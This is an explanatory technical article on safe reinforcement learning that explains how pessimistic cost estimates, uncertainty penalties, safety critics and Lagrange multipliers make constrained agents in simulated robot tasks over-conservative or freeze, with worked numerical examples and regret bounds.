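# Over-conservatism from pessimistic cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

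## Constrained learning and pessimistic estimates of cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the harm the agent may do along the way. The agent can only estimate that harm from its experience, so many methods make it assume nearly the worst where it has little experience. This assumption prevents accidents, but it can also make the agent miss out on reward it could have earned within the limit. This loss is called over-conservatism.

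In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, a small wheeled robot has to drive to a goal across a floor scattered with circular hazard zones, and the layout changes at the start of every episode, or run. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe this setup in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. A separate signal, the cost, equals 1 on each time step when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so the robot complies if it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode.

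The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write π for the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. J(π) is the expected return, the total reward in an episode; J_c(π) is the expected total cost; C is the cost limit. The agent must then

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ C.

Some authors discount both totals, multiplying the reward and cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. A policy that breaks the inequality counts as a violation, and so does a single episode whose cost exceeds C. Staying far below the limit does not improve a policy's ranking, so a robot with a cost of 5 ranks no higher than one with a cost of 24 and the same return. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

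### Why the agent misjudges cost

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could simulate every policy and discard the unsafe ones without an accident. Because the agent has to learn how the environment works, many safe methods fit a world model, which is a learned simulator of the environment. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual loop, in which the agent finds the best policy inside the model, runs it in the real environment, adds the new data and refits the model. Practice inside the model harms nobody, but the model is wrong in places, so a policy that meets the limit in the model may exceed it in reality.

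Optimisation makes matters worse because, left uncorrected, it favours policies whose cost the model underestimates. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) warns that a policy can "overfit" by exploiting the model's inaccuracies. Suppose the robot has never visited the left side of the room and its model wrongly predicts clear floor there. Among thousands of candidate policies, the one that cuts through the left side looks both fast and harmless, and the search selects it because of the error. An error that makes a route look too dangerous does not lead the robot to take that route.

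Ma and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, under a speed limit. Without any allowance for model error, it broke the limit in 80 of 100 training episodes. When Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforced the cost limit only on their model's average prediction, the agent violated it on both of their simulated balancing tasks.

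### Two kinds of uncertainty

The wheeled robot can be unsure of its future cost for two reasons. First, its wheels may slip at random, so the same command sometimes carries it into a hazard. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much the robot practices. Second, the robot may never have driven over some patch of floor. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more data would reduce. Pessimism should account only for epistemic uncertainty. The expected cost J_c already averages over random slips, so adding a penalty for them counts them twice, and that penalty doesn't shrink as the robot gathers data.

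The most common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is with an ensemble of neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, or that learn from different resamples of the data. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard version separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Each network predicts a bell curve over the next state instead of a single value. The width of the curve represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. The networks converge on the same answer where data are plentiful, but may disagree where data are scarce. The planner in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same separation. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) warns against using simple disagreement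 to measure aleatoric uncertainty, because it can mix the two.

In practice, penalties don't always follow these definitions neatly. For robots whose state is a list of numbers, Ma and colleagues base the penalty on the widest distribution that any network predicts. They use disagreement between networks only for agents that learn from images. Under Berger and colleagues' division, the width measures aleatoric uncertainty, so some of that penalty would probably remain however much the agent learned.

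A Bayesian world model offers another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the model parameters that fit the data, and each draw from the posterior is a complete simulator. To approximate the posterior, As and colleagues use the successive weights of one network during training, which takes less memory than an ensemble. They then run the same policy in several sampled simulators. If the simulated costs differ widely, the data are not sufficient to determine what the policy would do.

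Measures of model uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble, are not reliable gauges of danger. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of three predictors on a task in which a simulated arm pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the physical prediction error rose to 2.79 times its former level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its former level. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Berger and colleagues found that, over long simulated runs, the predictions of world models that learn from images drift towards familiar situations, where disagreement shrinks even though the simulation no longer matches reality. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the standard measure classes all the uncertainty as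 epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it. Penalties based on such measures can therefore be too low or too high. In the block-pushing task, they would fail to penalise the slippery floor and would make the agent too cautious after the harmless change of lighting.

### Two forms of pessimism

A pessimistic cost estimate is a prediction that the designer deliberately sets at the high end of what the data allow. In its most common form, the agent replaces the predicted cost c of each step with c + κu and requires that

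the expected total of c + κu stay at or below C.

Here u is the model's uncertainty about the state and action, and the penalty weight κ converts it into units of cost. Ma and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error, every policy that meets this tightened constraint also meets the true one.

In a hypothetical example, suppose the cost limit is 25, and a short cut past the hazards has a predicted cost of 15 and a total uncertainty of 2. With κ = 1, the pessimistic cost is 17, so the robot may take the short cut. With κ = 10, it is 35, so the robot must go around. If the true cost of the short cut is 15, the detour wasn't needed to stay within the limit.

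The alternative is to consider a whole set of plausible models and charge the policy the highest cost that any of them predicts:

the maximum of J_c(π, f), over all plausible models f, must not exceed C.

As and colleagues estimate this maximum by taking the highest cost among their sampled simulators. For reward, they use the most favourable simulator, to encourage the agent to explore. Vignola and colleagues require the policy to stay within the cost limit, minus a small margin, in each sampled model. In their example, a car must reach a goal without hitting tyres, and a policy is ruled out if it breaks the cost limit in even one sampled model.

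In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) connect the worst-case and penalty forms of pessimism. Searching through every plausible model for the worst is intractable, so they run the policy in a single central model and add an uncertainty penalty to its cost. With a suitable weight, the penalised cost is never lower than the worst-case cost, but it can be much higher. For example, when a robot crosses unfamiliar but empty floor, the penalty adds to the estimated cost at every uncertain step, whereas the worst-case cost rises only if some plausible model puts a hazard in the way or sends the robot into one later.

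### Safety critics and the Lagrange multiplier

Costs may arrive long after the action that caused them, and simulating every action to the end of an episode is slow. A safety critic avoids this simulation by learning to predict the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state. Training moves its prediction towards the cost just observed plus its own estimate for the next state, so high cost estimates spread backwards, step by step, to the actions that lead to a hazard. The critic can also be wrong, and designers often make it pessimistic. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses the highest prediction from an ensemble of critics, so that one low estimate cannot make a dangerous action look safe. The method also uses the higher of two estimates in its training target, so an overestimate at one state can spread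 to the states before it. Wendl and colleagues switch to a cautious fallback policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic critic's forecast reaches the limit.

The agent maximises J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − C), where the Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets the penalty per unit of cost. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above the limit C and lowers it, never below zero, if the cost was below C. OpenAI compares this to a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it. In practice, λ often does not adjust smoothly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that λ can lag behind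 changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) notes that a large λ can destabilise learning.

The multiplier λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of cost, while κ sets how much each unit of uncertainty adds to the estimated cost. In a method that uses both, each unit of uncertainty therefore lowers the agent's objective by λκ. If the algorithm also updates λ from the pessimistic estimate, λ can keep rising even when the real cost is well below the limit.

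### What counts as over-conservatism

Let π* be the best policy that satisfies the true cost limit. Over-conservatism is the return of π* minus the return of the policy the cautious agent adopts. It takes three forms, which need different remedies.

The plainest form of over-conservatism is freezing, where the agent incurs almost no cost because it does almost nothing. With the weight of the uncertainty penalty, κ, fixed at 10, Ma and colleagues' running robot finished with a return of −36.5, lower than the −29.3 from random movements. Its cost was 5.4, against a limit of 152. Agents can also freeze without an uncertainty penalty. In a car-racing task with a cost limit of zero, an agent that used a Lagrange multiplier instead learned to stay where it was.

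An agent can also stop exploring. It may still perform well, but it repeats the behaviour it knows and gathers no data about the rest of the environment. The loss is mostly in future improvements that it never makes, so its current return may not reveal the problem. As and colleagues cite this danger when they explain why they pair pessimism about cost with optimism about reward.

Settling for low return is harder to spot because the agent still performs the task and obeys the limit. With the weight κ fixed at 1, the running robot achieved a return of 1,092.9 at a cost of 111.5, more than a quarter below the limit. When Ma and colleagues let the algorithm adjust κ from observed cost, the return rose to 1,456.3 and the cost to 144.3. The cost was still within the limit, but an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes exceeded it, compared with none when κ was fixed.

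Low return alone does not prove over-conservatism, because meeting the true limit may require a lower return. HalfCheetah's reward is essentially its forward speed, and its cost is also its speed. An unconstrained agent earned a return of 2,791.3 at a cost of 296.9, and no policy could keep that return at half the speed. The drop from about 2,800 to about 1,450 is roughly due to the limit, and the further drop to 1,093 is due to over-conservatism. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, includes a family of velocity tasks with the same conflict between reward and cost.

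Elsewhere, the cost limit reduces return very little. On three Safety Gym tasks, As and colleagues' agent, which is pessimistic about cost, matched the return of a version of itself that ignored cost. Poor learning can also be mistaken for caution. On six tasks with a four-legged robot, the two Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested earned 0 and 5 per cent of an unconstrained agent's return. The limit may not fully explain these low returns, because the agent from As and colleagues later solved one of the six tasks within it.

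Measuring over-conservatism exactly requires the return of π*, which is available only in toy problems. Ma and colleagues had it for an 8-by-8 grid because they could compute the best permitted policy from the true dynamics. In larger environments, the closest substitute is the return of the best compliant policy any method has found. A better policy may exist, so this comparison tends to understate the loss.

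## How an uncertainty penalty shrinks the set of permitted policies

In the paper that introduced their method, CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), Ma and colleagues derive how large an uncertainty penalty must be to guarantee safety. In their test environment, a penalty that large would have ruled out every policy.

### Deriving the penalty

A policy π has expected discounted cost J_c(π) in the real environment and Ĵ_c(π) in the world model. The gap between the two can be broken down using hybrid runs, in which the model produces the first t transitions and the real environment produces the rest. A run is entirely real at t = 0 and becomes entirely simulated as t grows. Each increase of t by one hands one more transition to the model and slightly changes the expected cost, and the gap is the sum of these changes.

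Two neighbouring hybrids share their first t transitions and differ only in the next one. In state s, after action a, one hybrid draws the next state from the true distribution T and the other draws it from the model's distribution T̂. Both then continue in the real environment. If V(s′) is the true expected future cost from the next state s′, the change at this step is

γᵗ⁺¹ × (average of V(s′) under T − average of V(s′) under T̂),

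averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model. The agent can simulate those states and actions without risk.

The agent knows neither V nor T, so it needs an upper bound on this difference. Suppose V always lies between 0 and some number β. The total variation distance between T and T̂ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have no outcome in common. At a distance of d, the averages of V can differ by at most βd, because at worst the model has shifted a probability of d from the costliest state to a harmless one. If u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action, then

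J_c(π) ≤ the expected discounted total, in the model, of c + γβu.

An agent that keeps the right-hand side at or below the limit C therefore keeps the true cost at or below C. This requirement is the penalised constraint with the weight κ set to γβ. The guarantee holds for every policy that satisfies the constraint, including those the agent runs partway through training.

Where the states and actions are few enough to list, the agent can compute u by counting. Let |S| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions and n the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. Ma and colleagues set

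u = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / 8n )

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this covers the model's error for every state-action pair at once. To cover all K rounds of training, they multiply the number inside the logarithm by K.

### A worked example

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on an 8-by-8 grid with 64 states and four actions, or 256 state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05, the formula reduces to about 8.9/√n. The discount factor γ was 0.99 and the cost of a step was at most 1, so β can be as high as 1/(1 − γ) = 100. At that value, the penalty per step is 99u.

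| Visits to each pair | u | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.16 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 8.8 |
| 794,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no information about the model's error below about 80 visits, and very little at 100. Reducing u to 0.01 takes about 794,000 visits to each pair, or about 203 million samples in total. In each grid experiment the agent collected 15,000 samples, which would be 59 visits per pair if spread evenly.

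The cost limit in those experiments was 0.1. Even if this is a limit on the average cost per step, which is more lenient than a limit on the discounted total, no policy could have met it under the full penalty. If the agent had taken all 15,000 samples from a single pair and could stay there forever, that pair's u would be 0.073 and its penalty would be 7.2 per step, or 72 times the limit.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can leave the constrained problem without a solution. In practice, they replace u with κ/√n and search for a workable κ, starting from a high value, such as 10, and halving it until at least one policy satisfies the constraint. The theorem's formula gives κ ≈ 8.9, while the largest fixed value they tried on the grid was 0.1. The safety proof does not cover such small weights, so CAP relies on observed cost to correct them during training.

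### Why the bound is so loose

Much of the excess comes from β. A prediction error affects cost only if it confuses states with different future costs. If the model cannot predict whether a robot will drift left or right across an empty floor, T and T̂ may be far apart, but the future cost is the same. The penalty is still as large as if the error might replace a harmless state with the worst state in the environment.

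Algorithms for episodes of fixed length H use similar factors. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, multiply the uncertainty about transitions by H, as though an error in any transition could add H to the cost. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, observe that this cannot happen at every step, because the total cost of an episode is at most H. They bound the variance of future cost over the whole episode, which lets them replace a factor of 2H with 8√H, plus further terms that shrink with more data. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the main factor falls from 2,000 to about 250.

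The discounted penalty also adds up over steps. In the grid example, β contributes a factor of 100 at each step, and the discounted sum over steps contributes another 100. With u = 0.89 everywhere, the penalties sum to about 8,800, although no policy can incur a total cost above 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes this quadratic growth in the standard bound on model error and gives it as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

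*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces this kind of excess to how the standard bounds compound probabilities. Once a simulated run has departed from the real one, a second departure cannot add the same loss again, but the standard sum counts it in full. With u = 0.01, the standard sum gives a possible error of 99. Counting only the first departure gives about 50, which is still half of the largest possible cost. This correction therefore helps most when the model is poor, but the bound still depends on the horizon. The theoretical penalty weight that Wendl and colleagues derive for continuous environments also contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99.

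The penalty also adds the largest possible underestimate of cost at each step, as if the model's errors never cancelled. A real model overestimates cost in some places and underestimates it in others, so its errors partly cancel over an episode.

An agent that uses neural networks cannot count visits, so the designer has to choose a substitute for u. For their running robot, Ma and colleagues use the widest prediction in an ensemble. One badly fitted network can then set the penalty alone, and adding networks can raise this maximum but never lower it. When cost is either 0 or 1, their method adds the uncertainty to the network's raw score for "unsafe" and assigns a cost of 1 if the sum is above zero. A step that the network classifies as safe can therefore count as a certain violation because the agent has little experience of it.

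### Unfamiliar policies drop out first

Let U be the total uncertainty that a policy accumulates in the model. The policy satisfies the penalised constraint only if

κ ≤ (C − Ĵ_c(π)) / U.

Raising κ first excludes the policies with the least room under the cost limit per unit of uncertainty U. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot can take one of two routes. The first clips the edge of a hazard zone and has a cost of 20, but the robot has driven it hundreds of times, so U is 0.5. The second crosses empty floor and has a cost of 0, but the robot has rarely driven it, so U is 10. The penalty excludes the harmless route once κ exceeds 2.5 and the hazardous route once κ exceeds 10, so between those values the robot may take only the hazardous route.

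Danger has some effect, since a higher predicted cost leaves less room for the penalty. But predicted costs below the limit can differ by at most C, whereas uncertainty can differ by orders of magnitude between a familiar route and a new one. The counting formula for u has no term for hazards. Bura and colleagues note that their own penalty discourages the agent from trying whatever it has observed least.

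The penalty is especially likely to exclude the best permitted policy, π*. If the cost limit restricts return, the cost of π* usually equals the limit, C. When the model estimates that cost accurately, any positive κ raises the penalized estimate above C and excludes π* until the agent has no uncertainty left about it. How much return the agent loses depends on how well it can do with the policies that are still permitted.

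### Why little slack makes caution expensive

Regret measures this loss over the whole of training, as the return π* would have earned over K episodes minus the return the agent actually earned. To avoid violations from the first episode onward, the agent needs to know a safe baseline policy in advance. If the baseline's expected cost is C_b, its slack is C − C_b.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave an early algorithm of this kind, OptPess-LP. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. With high probability it never violates the constraint, and its regret is at most of the order of

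H³/(C − C_b) × √(|S|³|A|K),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Comparable algorithms that tolerate violations during training have H² in place of H³/(C − C_b). In these bounds, the requirement of zero violations therefore multiplies regret by H/(C − C_b). With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the factor is 50 for a baseline that costs 5, and 1,000 for a baseline that costs 24.

The proof explains where the factor comes from. Suppose π* costs exactly 25 and the penalty raises its estimated cost to 26. The agent cannot run π* in every episode, but it can flip a weighted coin before each one and run the baseline often enough to bring the average estimate down to 25. If the penalty adds ε to the cost of π*, and the agent knows the baseline's cost exactly, it must choose the baseline with probability

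ε / (C − C_b + ε).

With ε = 1 and a baseline that costs 5, the baseline runs in 1 episode out of 21. With a baseline that costs 24, it runs in every second episode, because each baseline episode is only one unit under the cost limit. If each step's reward is at most 1, a baseline episode can lose up to H in return, so the average loss per episode is at most about εH/(C − C_b). The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so the total loss over K episodes grows as √K.

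Early in training, the penalty can be so large that no policy is permitted, not even the baseline known to be safe. OptPess-LP then runs only the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between C_b and C. In the improved algorithm of Yu and colleagues, this phase lasts at most on the order of H³|S|²|A|/(C − C_b)² episodes, so halving the slack C − C_b quadruples the bound.

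An algorithm may do better in practice than these upper bounds, but OptPess-LP apparently does not. Liu and colleagues reported no experiments, but Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm and found that it ran the baseline "for long sequences", with regret that kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. With tighter penalties, Bura and colleagues removed a factor of √|S| from the regret bound, and Yu and colleagues removed a further √H. In a three-state test over 200,000 episodes, Yu and colleagues' algorithm had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. DOPE therefore gave up some return without becoming any safer. However, Yu and colleagues also changed the bonus that encourages exploration, so the test does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

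None of these improvements removes the factor H/(C − C_b), which Yu and colleagues attribute to the constraint itself. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) obtains a similar inverse dependence on slack for environments with too many states to list.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that some dependence on slack is unavoidable. They count the simulator samples an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best return. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the agent needs about as many samples as it would with no constraint. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), where ζ is the largest slack that any policy can achieve. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times as many samples for a slack of 10, and 10,000 times as many for a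 slack of 1. The agent has to estimate cost much more precisely than return, because a small error in estimated cost can make the best policy look forbidden. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports the same contrast for agents that must gather data by acting.

An agent that starts with a poor baseline can still reduce the loss. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the slack of the known baseline, d, from the largest slack that any policy achieves, ρ. Their algorithm first searches for a safer baseline, without violating the constraint, and only then optimizes return. Over T episodes, this reduces the regret from the order of √T/d to √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this falls from 100,000 to 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

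Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every such environment can improve on this order. Part of their argument compares two environments. In the first, the most rewarding action has a cost exactly at the limit, and in the second, its cost exceeds the limit by too little for the agent to detect within T episodes. To be safe in the second environment, the agent must often choose a less rewarding action. Because it cannot tell the two apart, it must do the same in the first, where the most rewarding action is permitted.

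## Why agents freeze when most actions look costly

An agent freezes when reward stops influencing what it does. Excluding good policies lowers the return it can reach but does not explain freezing, because the agent could still follow the best policy left. The cause can be the safety critic, which estimates costs, the multiplier λ, which weights those costs against reward, or a planner that ignores reward when every plan looks too costly.

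### The conservative safety critic

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately train a safety critic to overestimate cost. In their tasks, the cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. The limit C on that cost is therefore the highest probability of failure the designer will accept.

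The critic, Q_C, learns from recorded experience. For each recorded state s, let a be the action in the data and a′ an action that the current policy would choose there. Training minimises the average of

½ (Q_C(s, a) − target)² + α (Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, a′)),

where the target is the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The squared term pulls the estimates towards the data. The α term lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for the actions the policy now prefers. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted this term from conservative Q-learning, which underestimates the value of actions outside a fixed data set. They reversed its sign to overestimate cost.

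If the critic could adjust every estimate separately, the loss would be lowest at

Q_C(s, a) = target + α (p/q − 1),

where p is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and q is that action's share of the data for the state. Suppose α is 0.5 and the policy has begun to choose an action half the time, although it makes up only a tenth of the data. The formula adds 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 to the estimate, when a probability of failure cannot exceed 1. The new behaviour looks certain to fail, whatever its real danger. An action that the policy has mostly abandoned gets an estimate below its target.

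In practice the effect seems much milder. Bharadhwaj and colleagues got nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. They also restrict how much each update can change the policy, which probably keeps p close to q for most actions.

The critic also filters actions while the agent explores. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if Q_C(s, a) is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(C − F),

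where F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

This threshold is very strict. In the main experiments γ was 0.99 and C was 0.03, so even after a round without failures ε was only 0.0003. A critic that overestimated every action's probability of failure by 0.001 would reject them all. If F exceeds C, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass. When no candidate passes, the agent picks the one with the lowest estimate, and reward affects the choice only through the policy that proposed the candidates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that without the cap of 100 draws, a large enough overestimate would make the program draw actions forever. The cap lets the agent act, but it breaks the safety guarantee early in training, when the critic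 is least accurate.

They also derive a bound on how much safety slows learning. After T updates, the agent's return falls short of the best possible by at most

log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + (K/η) × (average λ so far),

where |A| is the number of actions, η is the learning rate and K is at most (1 − C) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)². The constant δ limits the change in the policy at each update. A stricter limit C raises K, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues read this as the price of safety. At their settings, however, the second part of K is about 5,600, so lowering C from 0.1 to 0 raises K by roughly 0.002 per cent. The average of λ matters far more. The last term disappears with training only if that average goes to zero. The proof assumes that λ falls throughout training, and an agent whose λ settles at a high value has no such assurance.

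The experiments are better evidence of the tradeoff. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, it cut failures during training by up to half and achieved similar or better task reward. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed the growth in reward. Even with C at 0, the agent failed quite often early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. So pessimism slowed these agents but did not freeze them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues expect that, without further assumptions, the method will fail on tasks that are hard to solve at all, such as those where the robot struggles to stay stable.

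### What inflated estimates do to the gradient

Besides filtering actions, the critic trains the actor, the network that chooses them. *SGPC* (2026) gives the actor's usual loss as

−Q_R(s, a) + λQ_C(s, a),

where Q_R is the predicted future reward. Training follows the slope of this loss, so the actor responds to how predicted cost changes from one action to another. If a critic added exactly 5 to every estimate, no slope would change and neither would the actor's update. The inflation does harm when it is uneven, because the slopes then lead the actor away from safe actions, or when it is so large that estimates reach a ceiling and the differences between them disappear.

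Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics inflate costs in safe regions so much that the reward has little influence. When λ is high, they argue, the critic marks nearly every action as unsafe, which leaves the actor with no useful direction. To measure the distortion, they mapped the costs predicted by three critics in CarGoal2, a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal among 20 hazards, and compared each map with the true costs. They tested a plain critic, a conservative critic and their own, which is pessimistic mainly where cost is uncertain and high.

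| Critic | Gradient error | Contrast error | Entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 2.50 ± 0.67 |
| Conservative | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 3.02 ± 0.27 |
| Bethell and colleagues' | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

The conservative critic's gradient error, the mean squared difference between the predicted and true slopes, varied widely but was more than three times the plain critic's and almost twenty times that of Bethell and colleagues' critic. It did best on contrast error, which measures how well a critic separates hazardous floor from safe floor. But it spread its predicted hazards across the floor, so it did worst on entropy error, which measures how tightly they cluster. An agent using the conservative critic could therefore tell dangerous places from safe ones on average and still get poor guidance about which way to steer.

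These measurements do not connect the distortion to freezing. The gradient error does not distinguish slopes that are too flat from steep slopes in the wrong places, and only flat slopes fit the account of a saturated critic. The maps also plot cost across the floor, whereas the actor follows slopes across actions. Finally, the distortion was measured on CarGoal2, where agents trained with all three critics reached the goal in every deployment run.

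### When the multiplier swamps the reward

An agent can freeze even with a perfectly accurate critic if λ grows too large. Suppose predicted reward and predicted cost have equally steep slopes for some action. They influence the actor equally at λ = 1, but at λ = 50 reward contributes only about 2 per cent of the total. Because many optimisers rescale each update to a similar size, a larger λ reduces the effect of reward instead of making the actor move faster. Nearly all of each update then goes towards reducing cost, even when cost is already within the limit.

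The way algorithms update λ makes such values likely. In the simplest version, each round adds η(J_c − C) to λ, where η is now the learning rate for λ. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.05, a policy that costs 75 raises λ by 2.5 per round, so λ reaches 50 after 20 rounds. If the agent then freezes and its cost falls to 0, λ drops by only 1.25 per round and takes 40 rounds to return to zero. Cost can exceed the limit by any amount but can fall below it by at most C, so λ falls more slowly when the limit is tighter and can never fall when the limit is zero.

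Ma and colleagues tested this situation in Car-Racing, where the agent sees the track from above and incurs a cost of 1 whenever a wheel skids, with a cost limit of 0. One comparison method, PPO-Lagrangian, combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier, and has no world model or uncertainty penalty. After a million steps, its cost was 0.0 and its return was −3.2, while random movements had a return of 3.9. Ma and colleagues report that the car stayed where it was. All 101 of its episodes with violations occurred in the first 200,000 steps, and its return did not improve over the remaining 800,000.

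With a limit of 152 in the running task, the same algorithm earned a return of 1,436.8 at a cost of 150.7, so it used almost all of the cost it was allowed. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a multiplier that cannot fall would produce this contrast. The stationary car was also the only agent on Car-Racing that met the limit. Ma and colleagues' own agent earned 21.7 at a cost of 0.4, so it still skidded occasionally. A car that drove slowly enough could presumably collect some reward without skidding.

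A cost limit above zero does not remove the problem. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) varied the cost limit on a Safety Gym navigation task for two methods without uncertainty penalties, one of which used a Lagrange multiplier. For both methods, return dropped sharply once the limit was small. The task did not require so large a loss, because their own planner earned more return at a similar cost.

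Better cost estimates would not steady λ either. For a fixed policy with cost c and a cost limit C, the λ term in the objective is λ(C − c), which is linear in λ. The λ that minimises it is therefore zero if c is below C and as large as the algorithm allows if c is above C. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this switching occurs even when the cost estimates are exact. Small updates make the jumps smaller, but λ can still oscillate as the policy changes in response. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in choosing the starting value, since a small λ permits violations and a large one slows learning.

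Using a separate λ for each state could in principle make the agent cautious only in dangerous states, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports severe oscillations when a network learns these multipliers with the standard update. It adds a quadratic penalty to damp the oscillations. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) combines λ with a second penalty whose coefficient never decreases, even after a long run of safe episodes.

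### When a planner finds no permitted plan

Many agents with a world model have no actor network to train. They plan afresh at every step, often with the constrained cross-entropy method. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to search over policies, and Ma and colleagues use it to search over sequences of actions. In the running task, their planner works as follows:

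1. It draws 500 sequences, each 30 steps long, from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. It simulates each sequence in the world model and adds up the reward and the penalised cost.
3. If at least 50 sequences meet the cost limit, it keeps the 50 of these with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost.
4. It fits a new distribution to the sequences it kept and repeats the process, five times in all.

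The fallback in step 3 ignores reward. Wen and Topcu designed it this way so that an agent starting with an unsafe policy could reach safe ones, and in their experiments the method always found a policy within the limit, while gradient-based methods did not. But a plan can exceed the limit either because it is dangerous or because its penalty is large, and the planner does not distinguish between the two. If κ is high, the planner ranks sequences mostly by uncertainty and keeps those that lead to the most familiar states. For a robot that has spent most of its time near its starting position, the least costly plan may be to stay there.

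This probably happened to the running robot when Ma and colleagues fixed κ at 10. Its cost was only a tenth of what random movements incurred, so it was holding itself nearly still. The reward included a small penalty for effort, so the robot could have earned about zero by applying no force, but its return was well below that. It was apparently using force to stay in place, as one would expect from a planner whose choices no longer depended on reward.

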